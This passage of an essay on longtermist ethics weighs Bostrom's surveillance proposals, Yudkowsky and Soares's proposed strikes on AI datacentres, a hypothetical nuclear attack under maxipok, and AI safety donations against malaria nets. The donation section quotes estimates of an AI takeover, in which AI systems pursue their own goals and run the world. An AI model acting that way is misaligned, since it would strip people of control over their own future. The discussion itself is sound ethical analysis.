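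The paper's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless humanity greatly strengthens both global governance and preventive policing, which stops people before they act. Bostrom's most extreme illustration was a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers check what it finds. He presented this as something that might be needed if a black ball turned up, but did not recommend building it now, and he warned that even a system kept switched off could fall into a tyrant's hands.

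Belfield objected that Bostrom was worried about the wrong people. The existential risks humanity has faced so far, such as nuclear and biological weapons, have come largely from state militaries and big companies, and he expected the same of AI and new biotechnology. If individuals pose little of the risk, watching everyone achieves little and isn't worth the cost. This is a good argument against mass surveillance today, but it wouldn't apply after someone drew a black ball. (How much value a permanent world government might sacrifice for safety is the subject of another case.)

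The proposals closest to real policy concern AI. In March 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide ban on large AI training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Countries would track the specialised chips that train AI and limit how much computing power anyone could use. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden datacentre, he argued, the signatories should be willing to destroy it in an airstrike. He wanted them to accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent such training runs, and to put preventing extinction by AI ahead of preventing a full nuclear exchange. He has since said he was not calling for a nuclear first strike.

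Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a more detailed proposal in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). An international treaty would require all powerful AI chips to be kept in monitored facilities. They suggested that nobody should be allowed to have more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without monitoring, and that research into more efficient ways of building AI should be illegal. If a government went ahead with a dangerous datacentre, other countries would first warn it that they feared for their lives and would have to destroy the datacentre. They would then do so by cyberattack, sabotage or conventional bombing, even if that government threatened nuclear retaliation.

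These proposals target a building instead of a population, and they include a treaty and a warning before any attack. They also rest on a very different estimate of the danger, since Yudkowsky and Soares think that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. On that estimate, one hardly needs to appeal to future generations to justify a strike, because the eight billion people alive now are in imminent danger.

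### Whether the attack would make humanity safer

Häggström himself suggested that annihilating Germany would destabilize international politics and could increase the risk of extinction from nuclear war by more than one in a million. In that case, even a president who followed maxipok literally should not attack.

Let q be the existential risk that the attack adds. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, the attack has positive expected value when

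(10⁻⁶ − q) × 10¹⁶ > 8.4 × 10⁷,

which is true if q is less than about 0.99 in a million. If the 84 million deaths counted for nothing, the limit would be exactly one in a million. Killing a whole country therefore changes the answer by less than 1%, and nearly everything depends on whether the attack adds more risk than it removes.

A nuclear attack on Germany would almost certainly create existential risk of its own. Germany has a military alliance with Britain and France, which both have nuclear weapons, and Russia would see a huge nuclear attack in Europe and have minutes to decide what it meant. The lunatic might also survive in a bunker, or have left the country. Closing the borders and working with the German police would remove some of the risk without any of these dangers. Maxipok requires comparing all the available options, so the attack would have to do better than these measures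 too.

This answer depends on the facts of the case. If the lunatic were on a remote island with 100,000 inhabitants and no allies, destroying the island might add very little risk, and a defender of maxipok with no other objection would have to recommend it. Häggström also wondered whether world leaders could be trusted to understand the side effects of an attack.

Bombing an AI datacentre has side effects too. Suppose that bombing one in a nuclear-armed country carries a 5% chance of a war that kills five billion people, and that one such war in a hundred leads to permanent collapse. The strike then causes 250 million deaths in expectation and adds 0.05 percentage points of existential risk. Someone who counts only people alive now should support it if the datacentre has more than about a 3% chance of killing everyone. A follower of maxipok should support it if the chance is above 0.05%,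 because a war that humanity recovers from leaves the future intact. Parfit's comparison of the two nuclear wars helps explain how someone could put preventing extinction ahead of preventing nuclear war. But Yudkowsky's estimate is far above both thresholds, so he disagrees with people who reject airstrikes mainly about how likely the catastrophe is, and much less about the value of future lives.

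Some defenders of longtermism doubt that the interests of future and present people often conflict in practice. One commenter on Phil Torres' article argued that preventing pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters is also good for people alive today, and expected many longtermists to abandon the theory if it ever demanded something terrible. Another replied that either longtermists don't really act on their theory, or the conflicts exist and they haven't noticed them. The AI proposals suggest that at least some of the conflicts are real, since people who fear extinction are willing to accept a risk of nuclear war.

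### Estimates made under pressure

In 2013, Bostrom warned that leaders could use speculative talk of risk "to rationalize self-serving aggressive action", build oppressive security bureaucracies or restrict civil liberties. Existential risks require people to act before anything has gone wrong, which few institutions can do well, and he thought clumsy attempts could easily increase existential risk overall. He suggested that as societies worry more about existential risk, they might try to worry less about smaller dangers such as terrorist attacks, to keep the total amount of fear about the same.

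The Iraq war gives some support to this warning. In October 2002 US intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. If agencies can be wrong when they are highly confident, a one-in-a-million estimate about an unknown person with an unknown weapon deserves little trust.

But an unreliable estimate can also be too low. Bostrom pointed out that when a scientific analysis gives a disaster a minute probability, the chance of a serious mistake in the analysis may be much larger, and most of the danger may come from that chance. By the same reasoning, the lunatic could be a hundred times more dangerous than the CIA believes. Uncertainty alone is therefore not a reason for the president to hold back. The case for restraint is that an attack would certainly kill people to prevent a danger that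 is only a guess, and that leaders who already want a war have a strong incentive to exaggerate the danger.

Another problem with acting on evidence this weak is that there is so much of it. An intelligence service could probably produce a hundred reports of one-in-a-million threats. If a president responded to each by destroying a different country with Germany's population, the attacks would kill 8.4 billion people, roughly the world's population, to remove a total risk of around one in 10,000. Each attack is justified by its expected value when considered alone, but a policy of making all of them would cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. Someone who follows maxipok should therefore choose a single policy for all such reports and reject the policy of attacking every time.

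That objection weakens as the evidence improves. Reports of a 50% chance of human extinction would be rare, and a president could respond to each one without destroying the world. Bostrom's requirement that the probability be high therefore has a practical justification as well as a moral one.

### One actor among many

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described another source of error in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). If several people can each take an action alone, and each judges independently whether it is a good idea, the one who acts tends to be the one who most overestimates its value. The more people there are, the more likely someone is to act when nobody should. This happens even if they all mean well and are usually right.

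Suppose that each of the nine countries with nuclear weapons considers whether to attack Germany, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it should. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them attacks is

1 − 0.95⁹ = 37%.

If at least five of the nine had to agree, the chance of a mistaken attack would be about one in 30,000. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommended that people in this position give weight to what the others think, for example by sharing their evidence, accepting a vote or deferring to an institution that can decide for everyone. A president who finds that no other government wants to attack should treat this as evidence of a mistake.

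The size of the effect depends on how many countries could act alone and on whether they make different mistakes. If all nine rely on the same false CIA report, a vote provides much less protection. There may also be no time to vote. Bostrom argued in 2002 that broad consensus among countries is slow, difficult and often impossible to reach, so a powerful country or coalition might have to act alone. The two papers are compatible, but following both would be hard, because a government would have to be confident enough to act without agreement while recognising that the lack of agreement is a reason to be less confident.

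The curse can also favour inaction. If each of the nine countries has a veto, one government that wrongly opposes a good attack can prevent it. With AI, the curse applies most directly to the companies and governments that build it. If ten developers each decide independently whether a new system is safe enough to train, the first to go ahead is likely to be one that underestimates the danger. A treaty like the one Yudkowsky and Soares want would take the decision away from individual developers. A country that bombed another's datacentre without such a treaty would be open to the same objection as the developers.

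### Prohibitions that hold whatever the numbers

Changing the example can remove all these objections. The country could be isolated, the evidence could be excellent, and the president could be the only person able to act. Even then, a side constraint against killing innocent people would forbid the attack.

Leading longtermists have endorsed limits of this kind, though for mixed reasons. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argued that naive calculations in favour of doing harm for good consequences are almost never correct in practice. He added that people should respect side constraints even in the rare cases where breaking them would make the long-term future better, partly because nobody can be certain that consequences are all that matter. In *The Precipice*, Ord told readers not to act unilaterally or without integrity, however much is at stake, and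 warned that one person who did so could damage the whole cause. Ord's warning and MacAskill's first point concern the likely results of breaking the rules, so they belong with the objections about bad estimates. MacAskill's second point and Häggström's absolute prohibition are true side constraints.

Such a constraint is plausible when we consider what the attack does to each person. Suppose the lunatic has a one-in-a-million chance of success. The attack takes away each German's 99.9999% chance of surviving the plot and gives everyone else an extra one-in-a-million chance of surviving. No German could reasonably be expected to accept this. Adding up the expected benefits favors the attack only because it combines tiny benefits to billions of people, most of whom may never exist.

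If the lunatic is 99% likely to succeed, the complaint on behalf of the Germans is much weaker. Each of them loses a 1% chance of survival, while billions of others gain a 99% chance. If the lunatic is certain to succeed, the Germans will die whatever the president does, but an absolute prohibition still forbids the attack. Some people accept that conclusion because they think it matters who does the killing, not only how many die. Others find it hard to believe that a moral rule meant to protect people could require letting everyone die.

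Many philosophers who accept side constraints leave room for such cases. Robert Nozick, who gave the idea its name in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), declined to say whether the constraints are absolute or may be violated to avoid a "catastrophic moral horror". Michael Walzer argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that a government may deliberately kill civilians in a "supreme emergency", when the danger is both imminent and terrible. He thought Britain's bombing of German cities might have been justified when a Nazi victory seemed close and Britain had no other way to prevent it, but not later in the war, when neither was true.

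A constraint against killing innocent people that can be overridden above some threshold limits maxipok only if the threshold requires a high probability of catastrophe, as Bostrom and Walzer both do, or leaves out people who may never exist. Suppose instead that the constraint allows killing one innocent person whenever this would save at least 100 lives in expectation. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, attacking Germany would save about 120 lives for each person killed, even if the probability of catastrophe were one in a million, so the constraint would allow it. A higher threshold would rule out the attack on this estimate, but larger estimates of the number of future lives would exceed that threshold too. Requiring a high probability makes the cut-off somewhat arbitrary, since a slightly less likely catastrophe would forbid what a slightly more likely one allows. But a threshold based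 only on expected lives saved, including future lives, would allow the killing that the constraint was supposed to forbid.

Constraints also differ in what they prohibit. Driving a car risks killing innocent people, so a ban on every action that might do so would forbid nearly everything. A more common version prohibits killing innocent people deliberately, as an end or a means, but allows some deaths as a side effect of attacking a legitimate target. This version forbids the president from destroying Germany, because that means killing everyone there to be sure of killing one person. A pilot who bombs a datacentre at night does not need anyone to die, but the strike may still be wrong if the expected deaths, including those from any war that follows, are disproportionate to the danger. Judging this requires estimating how likely the AI is to kill everyone, so the constraint does not resolve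 the main disagreement about an airstrike.

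## Donating to AI safety or to malaria prevention

The ban on killing innocent people protects Germany in Häggström's example, but it doesn't protect people at risk of malaria, because a donor who funds AI safety instead of mosquito nets kills nobody. In a 2019 draft of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill imagined such a donor, Shivani, who has $10,000, wants to spend it in whatever way would most improve the world, and will consider any cause. She acts out of impersonal concern for humanity, so maxipok applies to her.

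### What $100 buys

In the revised paper, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) compared several uses of Shivani's money. Insecticide-treated nets save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives and her $10,000 saves 2.5. Greaves and MacAskill treated this rate as a rough upper limit on the good that money can do within the next century or so, and left out any longer-run effects of the nets.

For AI safety they had no hard evidence, so they chose figures they considered very cautious. They assumed at least a 0.1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, and that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent it in at least 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. The $1 billion then reduces existential risk by

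0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵,

and each $100 reduces it by 10⁻¹².

The value of that reduction depends on how many people will live if nothing goes wrong. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is 10²⁴ future lives. Their low estimate, 10¹⁸, would follow from a one-in-a-billion chance that humans fill the solar system. The restricted estimate, 10¹⁴, assumes that humanity stays on Earth for a million years, with ten billion lives a century. The table gives the number of lives that $100 saves, or the equivalent in value.

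| Use of $100 | Cut in existential risk | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | Not counted | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Asteroid detection up to 2012 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 10⁻¹² | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

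The second row describes NASA's Spaceguard Survey, which had cost $71 million by 2012. Greaves and MacAskill assumed that the impact of an asteroid at least 10 kilometres wide would have a 1% chance of ending humanity, and that advance warning would let people cut that chance by a twentieth. Thorstad reports their result as fourteen cents per life saved. Dividing $71 million by 500 million lives gives fourteen cents, but Greaves and MacAskill's figure is 500 million lives for every $100, not for the whole survey. On their main estimate, saving a life therefore cost a tiny fraction of a cent. It cost 20 cents on the low estimate and $2,000 on the restricted estimate, which is half the cost of saving a life with nets.

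Further asteroid detection does much less good per dollar because astronomers have already found nearly all of the largest asteroids. On the restricted estimate, nets do more good than either further detection or pandemic preparation. Only AI safety does more good than nets by a wide margin on all three estimates, and its figures are supported by the least evidence.

### If AI safety work does a thousand times less

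If $1 billion prevents an AI catastrophe in only one case in 100,000, instead of one in 100, each $100 reduces existential risk by 10⁻¹⁵. That reduction is worth a billion lives on the main estimate, 1,000 on the low estimate and 0.1 on the restricted one. AI safety still comes first on all three, but on the restricted estimate it does only four times as much good as nets and twice as much as the original asteroid survey. For AI safety to do only as much good as nets, the one-in-100 figure would have to be 4,000 times lower on the restricted estimate and 40 million times lower on the low one.

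A shorter future can change the ranking. On Thorstad's assumption of a constant 20% risk per century, surviving this century is worth about 50 billion lives. With Greaves and MacAskill's original figures, $100 for AI safety is worth 0.05 lives, twice as much as $100 for malaria nets. If AI safety work reduces risk by only a thousandth as much as those figures assume, nets are 500 times better.

Greaves and MacAskill themselves described a case in which donating to AI safety does less good than donating to malaria prevention. If the future holds 10¹⁴ lives, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and $1 billion removes 0.001% of that risk, then $100 for AI safety is worth 0.001 lives. They considered this combination of assumptions unreasonable, but acknowledged that others disagree and that the numbers need much more research.

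The figures also depend on the assumption that safety work helps more often than it hurts. Research meant to make AI safer can speed up the development of dangerous systems or commit the field to a bad approach. If the work makes things better in 50.05% of the cases where it affects the outcome, and worse in the other 49.95%, its net benefit is a thousandth of what it would be if it always helped. If the percentages are reversed, Shivani's gift increases existential risk, and it does more harm the larger the future is. Greaves and MacAskill thought it too pessimistic to say that success is no more likely than harm. That seems right for the field as a whole, but it doesn't show that any particular project helps, so Shivani would need to look closely at what she funds.

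### Three probabilities

People who call AI safety a long shot may mean that an AI catastrophe is unlikely, that the field's combined work is unlikely to prevent one, or that one donor's money is unlikely to change the outcome.

Many experts think the chance of a catastrophe is far from tiny. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field 2026, *Sock puppets*). By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and run the world, and anyone who tries to stop them is as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

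A week later, Christiano told the podcaster Patel, in *Paul Christiano* (2026), that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers move at full speed without precautions. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on its safety committee, but Constantin notes in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026) that he was speaking as a private citizen.

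Other researchers' estimates vary widely. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, quoted by a reader of Lewis (2022), *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would have extremely bad long-run effects, such as human extinction. Almost half gave at least 10%, and a quarter gave zero. Only 17% of the people invited replied, and the survey is now four years old. Still, anyone who puts the risk below one in 1,000 has to be very confident that most of these respondents are wrong.

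The chance that the field's work prevents a catastrophe is smaller than the chance that one is coming, because the work also has to succeed. Patel reports that Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The chance that Shivani's $10,000 prevents a catastrophe is smaller still, since she provides only one hundred-thousandth of $1 billion. The table gives all three probabilities, first with Greaves and MacAskill's figures and then with a 10% risk of catastrophe. Both columns assume that $1 billion prevents 1% of catastrophes.

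| Event | Cautious figures | 10% risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| An AI catastrophe is coming | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| $1 billion of work prevents it | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Shivani's $10,000 makes the difference | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 million |

Dividing the effect by the size of the gift in this way assumes that a small donation does a proportional share of the good that a large one does. Greaves and MacAskill considered the possibility that it does less, but thought it more likely that the first dollars do the most good, because donors fund the best projects first.

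If the risk is high enough, AI safety can be the better choice even counting only people alive today. If the catastrophe would kill all 8.3 billion of them, $100 saves 0.008 lives on the cautious figures, a third as many as nets. At a 10% risk it saves 0.8, over 30 times as many as nets. The two save equally many at a risk of about 0.3%. This result depends heavily on the guess that $1 billion prevents 1% of catastrophes. If the true figure is a thousand times smaller, nets are about 30 times better for people alive today, even at a 10% risk. Greaves and MacAskill made their guess when only one major foundation focused on AI risk, spending less than $30 million a year on it. They called this neglect crucial to their argument. Extra money probably does less now that the field is bigger.

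### Whether one in a million is too small to bother with

Gregory Lewis wrote his post for people who worry that acting on a risk of one in 1,000 means falling for Pascal's mugging. He argued that people routinely and sensibly guard against risks of one in a million. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and crashes due to engine failure kill people on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still rehearse engine failures in simulators and plan for one before every take-off. Each rehearsal reduces the risk by less than one in a million, because a pilot who skipped it would probably cope anyway.

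Voting is similar. In an election with n voters, the chance that one vote decides the result is between 1/n and 10/n, so it is below one in a million when more than ten million people vote. Voting may still be worthwhile if the better government would benefit millions of people. Lewis suggested that work on existential risk could resemble safety engineering, in which each person makes an unlikely disaster slightly less likely, without expecting to be a hero.

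His examples show that a low chance of catastrophe is no reason to ignore it, but they give less support to Shivani. Lewis set his threshold at one in a million and said that 10⁻¹⁰ "seems reasonably pascalian". On the cautious figures, that is exactly the chance that her gift makes the difference. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, the chance is one in 100 million, still well below his threshold. One commenter similarly said that people may worry less about whether the disaster is likely than about whether they can do anything about it.

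Lewis anticipated part of this. He noted that people can divide almost any sensible precaution into pieces so small that each one looks pointless, such as looking both ways before crossing a particular road on a particular day. He therefore suggested that it is enough for the chance to exceed one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing things up. The field's $1 billion passes that test on either set of figures, and Shivani can think of her gift as part of it. (The case of the stranger in the pub covers formal theories of when to ignore small probabilities.)

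Greaves and MacAskill likewise found the societal case clearer than the individual one. The closest everyday comparison they found for Shivani's gift was wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive, which lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion. They doubted that people wear seat belts on such drives for that reason. They were inclined to trust intuitions about society's choices and to distrust intuitions about very small probabilities.

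The philosopher Richard Chappell replied to Lewis that the quality of the evidence matters more than the size of the number. Election results and astronomical surveys can justify a probability of one in a trillion, but a more or less made-up number could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Lewis agreed that the weakness of the evidence matters, but wanted people to account for it by lowering their estimate and then to act on the new one. Another commenter gave the example of multiplying five guesses, each uncertain by a factor of ten. If all five are ten times too high, the result is 100,000 times too high. An error that large would put nets ahead of AI safety on the restricted estimate of the future, but not on the low or main estimates.

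### A large sacrifice for a small chance of mattering

A more troubling reply to Lewis begins with Pascal's original wager, in which a person devotes much of their life to a religion on the chance that it is true. One commenter said that this would still feel like a trick if the religion had a 1% chance of being true, because the commitment is so large. Putting on a seat belt takes almost no effort, but someone who devotes a career or most of their donations to AI safety gives up nearly all the other good they could have done, and will very probably make no difference to whether the catastrophe happens.

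The contrast with ordinary precautions is greater over a lifetime. The commenter put the lifetime risk of dying in a car crash at about 1%, and seat belts remove a decent part of it. A person could ignore any lifetime benefit with less than about a one-in-1,000 chance of mattering and still wear a seat belt. If Shivani gives $10,000 a year for nets over 40 years, she would save about 100 lives. The same money given to AI safety has a one-in-250-million chance of preventing an AI catastrophe on the cautious figures, or one in 2.5 million if the risk of catastrophe is 10%.

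Treating donors as a group makes the gamble look more reasonable only up to a point. If 100,000 people each give $10,000 to AI safety, on the cautious figures they have a 99.999% chance of not preventing a catastrophe, while the same money spent on nets would have saved 250,000 people. With a 10% risk, that chance is still 99.9%. Most people find the group's gamble reasonable only if both the risk and the field's ability to reduce it are substantial. If the risk is 10% and $1 billion reduces it by a tenth, the donors have a 1% chance of saving everyone, which is much more like ordinary disaster prevention.

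People who want to be reasonably confident that their life's work did some good might accept Lewis's examples and still decline to give everything to AI safety, because the size of the sacrifice matters to them apart from the expected value. This doesn't refute the expected-value argument, which already takes the low probability into account.

### Duties the rule leaves alone

Maxipok covers only impersonal altruism, so Shivani can put her own family first. Greaves and MacAskill allow that it may always be permissible to save one's own child, whatever is at stake. Special duties can also come first, and Thorstad mentions duties to repair past wrongs. If Shivani's fortune came from a company that harmed people in a malarial region, she may owe them nets or compensation, and that debt would be separate from her charitable budget.

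These limits leave people free to live much of their ordinary lives, but they do little to justify giving to malaria prevention over AI safety, because most donors have no special connection to the people who need bed nets. Greaves and MacAskill argue that once Shivani has set aside $10,000 for the good of humanity, choosing AI safety violates no serious side constraint and requires no great personal sacrifice. Because so much is at stake, they think she is then morally required to choose an option close to the best.

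Some philosophers reject that step because they deny that tiny benefits to many people can together outweigh one person's death. Shivani's gift improves each living person's chance of surviving by at most one in 10 billion on the cautious figures. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a British citizen deciding whether to fight in the Second World War also made only a tiny difference to any one other person, yet may have had a duty to fight. They concede that nobody in the war example gives up a chance to save many identified people. It isn't obvious that Shivani does either, since she can't know which children the nets would save.

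### Splitting the money between moral outlooks

A donor who is unsure about the impersonal view might give some money to each cause. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, called this policy worldview diversification, which means putting substantial resources behind each outlook the donor finds plausible. Bostrom has suggested a moral parliament, an idea he developed with Ord. Each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability of being true, and the delegates bargain over what to do. If Shivani gives 60% of her credence to the impersonal view and 40% to a view that counts only people alive now, a proportional split would send $6,000 to AI safety and $4,000 to nets, which is enough to save one life.

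AI safety, however, has the higher expected value when both views are taken into account. On the restricted estimate, $100 for AI safety is worth 100 lives if the impersonal view is right and 0.008 if only living people count, while $100 for nets saves 0.025 lives on either view. Even if Shivani gives the impersonal view only a 1% chance of being right, AI safety is worth about one life per $100, or 40 times as much as nets. Her credence would have to fall to about one in 6,000 for nets to be equally good. Larger estimates of the future population would lower that figure much further, so moral uncertainty alone barely weakens the priority of existential safety.

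Splitting therefore needs a justification other than expected value. The two views may have no common unit, in which case it makes no sense to multiply their values by probabilities and add the results. Splitting may also be fairer to both views, since one shouldn't settle every choice simply because the stakes are higher on that view. Diminishing returns are another reason to split, but mainly for large donors. A foundation with billions may run out of good AI safety projects, while Shivani's $10,000 will hardly change the value of the next dollar.

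Whether the split is principled depends partly on how she treats other cases. If she caps AI safety's share because its numbers are so large, she should also cap the share of any view with equally extreme numbers, including one that counts trillions of insects and any she likes. She also shouldn't need to divide the AI safety share with asteroid detection, because the same moral outlook favours both and AI safety does far more by its standards. If she chooses the percentages only after seeing that the calculation gives nothing to malaria prevention, and changes them whenever she dislikes the result, she is just avoiding an unwelcome conclusion.

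Other people's donations make it harder to justify splitting the gift. In their 2019 draft, Greaves and MacAskill pointed out that most people and institutions favour near-term benefits, which leaves good long-term projects without funding. If Shivani wants the world's charitable spending to reflect a fair split, she should probably give all $10,000 to AI safety, because present needs already receive far more than 40% of the total. She has a reason to split her own gift only if she thinks it should reflect her own moral uncertainty, whatever others do. That position is coherent, but if she holds it, she is no longer simply trying to do the most good, and she follows maxipok with only part of her money.

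### Money and attention for present injustice

The philosopher Alice Crary argues in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023) that prioritising existential risk draws money and attention away from current suffering and leaves its causes unexamined. Her main example is climate change, which MacAskill and Ord treat as less urgent than AI or engineered diseases because it is less likely to end humanity. Crary replies that climate change is already killing and displacing people, and that the harm falls most heavily on racialised and Indigenous groups made vulnerable by past injustice. She thinks longtermism attracts rich donors because it lets them see themselves as saviours without questioning the system that made them rich.

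Crary would not be satisfied if Shivani bought nets, because she has a related objection to effective altruism, the movement that seeks to do the most good per dollar and from which longtermism grew. She argues that by focusing on separate, measurable interventions such as medical aid, effective altruists neglect the political causes of poverty and weaken the movements that could challenge them. The philosophers Jeff Sebo and Peter Singer have replied that effective altruists could in principle assess social movements and use evidence from history and sociology. Crary answers that people can't recognise systematic injustice from a detached point of view that treats all wellbeing as interchangeable.

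Sebo and Singer have the stronger argument in this exchange, because a donor can study the history of an injustice and still ask which campaign against it is likely to help most. Crary is right, though, that donors may neglect benefits they find hard to measure. The effect of $1 billion on the risk from AI is also hard to measure, so a donor who accepts a guess about it can't reasonably dismiss a political campaign because its effects are uncertain.

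Singer also criticises the focus on extinction, but would redirect money to education and reducing poverty, which he thinks are about as likely as almost anything else to improve the long-term future. If humanity is not at a turning point, the money will still have done good, which appeals to cautious donors. But it would be surprising if the best way to help people today were also the best way to prevent an AI catastrophe, and Greaves and MacAskill think this is unlikely to be true of bed nets.

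Defenders can also point out that their claim is about the next dollar, not every dollar. Greaves and MacAskill weren't sure that their conclusion would hold if the world already spent 10% of its income on the best long-term projects. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney similarly find that the standard arguments establish a minimal view but not necessarily a more expansive one. Giving existential risk priority for the next $1 billion therefore doesn't justify neglecting everything else. Still, each $10,000 that goes to AI safety instead of nets means about 2.5 more deaths from malaria.

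Crary attacks the reasoning by which trillions of possible people outweigh those who suffer now. Estimates like Christiano's weaken this objection, because if AI has a 10% chance of taking over within a year, the people at risk include the poor and displaced people she wants to protect. She also objects to the power of wealthy donors, since tax exemptions let them redirect public money towards their own priorities with little accountability to voters. That objection applies even if the donors are right about AI.

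## Government spending to prevent an AI catastrophe

An elected government spends other people's money and has to justify its choices to them, whereas private donors answer to hardly anyone. Many governments already use cost-benefit analysis as a standard way to decide how much to spend on safety, funding a project if its benefits, measured in money, exceed its costs. This method can justify spending far more on preventing an AI catastrophe than governments do now, even without counting future generations. Unlike maxipok, it also sets a limit on that spending.

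### The value of a statistical life

Officials compare lives with dollars using the value of a statistical life, which is the total a group would pay for small reductions in risk that together save one life on average. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life would be $10 million. The figure isn't the price of any particular person's life, and few people would agree to die for that amount.

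Economists estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or by studying what they spend on smoke alarms and how much extra pay they demand for dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets the current figure at $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million in 2012 because prices and incomes have risen.

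A round $10 million makes the arithmetic easier. If an AI catastrophe would kill all 330 million Americans, lowering its probability by 0.1 percentage points is worth

0.001 × 330 million × $10 million = $3.3 trillion.

Reducing the risk of catastrophe by 10⁻⁸, as in Bostrom's example, saves 3.3 American lives in expectation. That is worth $33 million, enough to pay for a modest research programme.

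Counting future people greatly increases the value of reducing the risk. With Bostrom's Earth-only estimate of 10¹⁶ lives, the reduction of 10⁻⁸ saves 100 million lives. At the same $10 million per life, it is worth $10¹⁵, about eight times what the world produces in a year. No government could pay that, and the calculation also misuses the $10 million figure, which measures what living people will pay for their own safety and depends on their incomes. Nobody has shown that they would pay close to that much for each person who might live in the future.

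### Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit test

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley warn longtermists against combining their own estimates of the benefits with the price thresholds that governments use. They argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter.

They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. For the next 100 years they use Ord's estimates, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe is

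1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) = 17%,

or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five of every nine people, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years. That is roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley then consider a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over a decade. It includes prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and research on AI safety. They assume that the package lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which saves 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the official range for 2021, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. This falls to $646 billion if it is discounted at 7% a year and treated as all arriving at the end of the decade. About $517 billion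 of that goes to Americans who are already alive, which is enough on its own to exceed the package's cost.

The argument's weak point is its estimate that the package would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours, and find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This illustrates the size of the reduction but gives no evidence for it. On their most conservative assumptions, the package's benefits would be less than its costs if it lowered the risk by less than about 0.06 points. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate. With that figure, a 3% discount rate and a value of $11.8 million per life, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

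AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the package. On the conservative assumptions, that money is well spent if it lowers the risk by more than about 1.5 in 100,000. Greaves and MacAskill cautiously guessed that $1 billion would lower it by one in 100,000, so $10 billion would easily lower it by enough unless returns diminish very quickly.

By the same guess, spending $1 billion on AI safety would save 83,000 people alive today, at about $12,000 each, or three times the cost of saving a life with malaria nets. Only 3,300 of those people are American, so the cost per American life is about $300,000. That is still a bargain for a government that will pay $10 million to save a citizen. The programme can therefore be well worth funding for the US government even if an impartial donor who cares only about people alive today would do better to buy malaria nets.

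### What longtermists should ask governments for

Shulman and Thornley contrast this approach with what they call a strong longtermist policy, which treats the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad. Under such a policy, a government might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, and build underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilization and never rejoin the outside world. It would pay for this by raising taxes and cutting pensions, medical care, parks and the arts. A democratic government that tried this would lose its voters' support.

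They also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much. Many of the best projects for protecting the future also save living people cheaply, and later projects achieve less because earlier ones have removed part of the danger. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread, and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research could halve the first probability, and better monitoring could halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point, but adding the other removes only another quarter of a point.

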